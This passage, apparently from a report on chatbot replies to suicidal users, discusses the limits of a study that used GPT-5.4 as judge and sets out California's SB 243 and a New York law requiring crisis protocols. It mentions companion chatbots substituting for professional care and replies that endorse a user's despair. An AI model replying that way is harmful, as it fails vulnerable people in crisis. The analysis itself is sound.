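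The exact rates are uncertain too. Six experts approved the definitions of the behaviours but did not check GPT-5.4's labels against the transcripts. Only two-thirds of them accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion apps when users had a plan. OpenAI makes both GPT-5.4, the judge, and GPT-5.5, which could bias the comparison, although Claude still did better. The simulated users reflected life in Singapore and sometimes wrote in Singlish, so results could differ elsewhere.

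All these tests score replies, and a simulated user cannot later call a friend, see a doctor or attempt suicide. The tests can therefore show that one chatbot follows prevention guidance more closely than another, but not that its users are less likely to die by suicide.

### Legal duties on replies

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, allows a company to offer a companion chatbot only if it has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish details of the protocol. A similar New York law requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal ideation and refer users to crisis services. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, an article for the app company Veisund, also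 counts two state laws that require a crisis protocol.

Liao and colleagues write that no mandatory safety standards exist specifically for companion chatbots. These laws are counterexamples, but they leave much of a reply's content open. A reply containing only a referral would provide the required notice without asking any questions. A reply agreeing that nothing would ever improve might break California's rule on content, but a court would have to decide whether the rule covers a statement that doesn't mention suicide.

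According to Partnership on AI, one difficulty companies face is that some legal requirements contradict one another or lack evidence. A requirement to give a crisis number has reasonable support, but a chatbot can meet it and still endorse the user's despair.

From July 2027, SB 243 will also require companies to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referral notices they issued in the previous year. A rising number could mean better detection, more false alarms or more users in crisis. The state would learn more if companies also reported how many people used the referrals and had outside clinicians check a sample of the replies that accompanied them.
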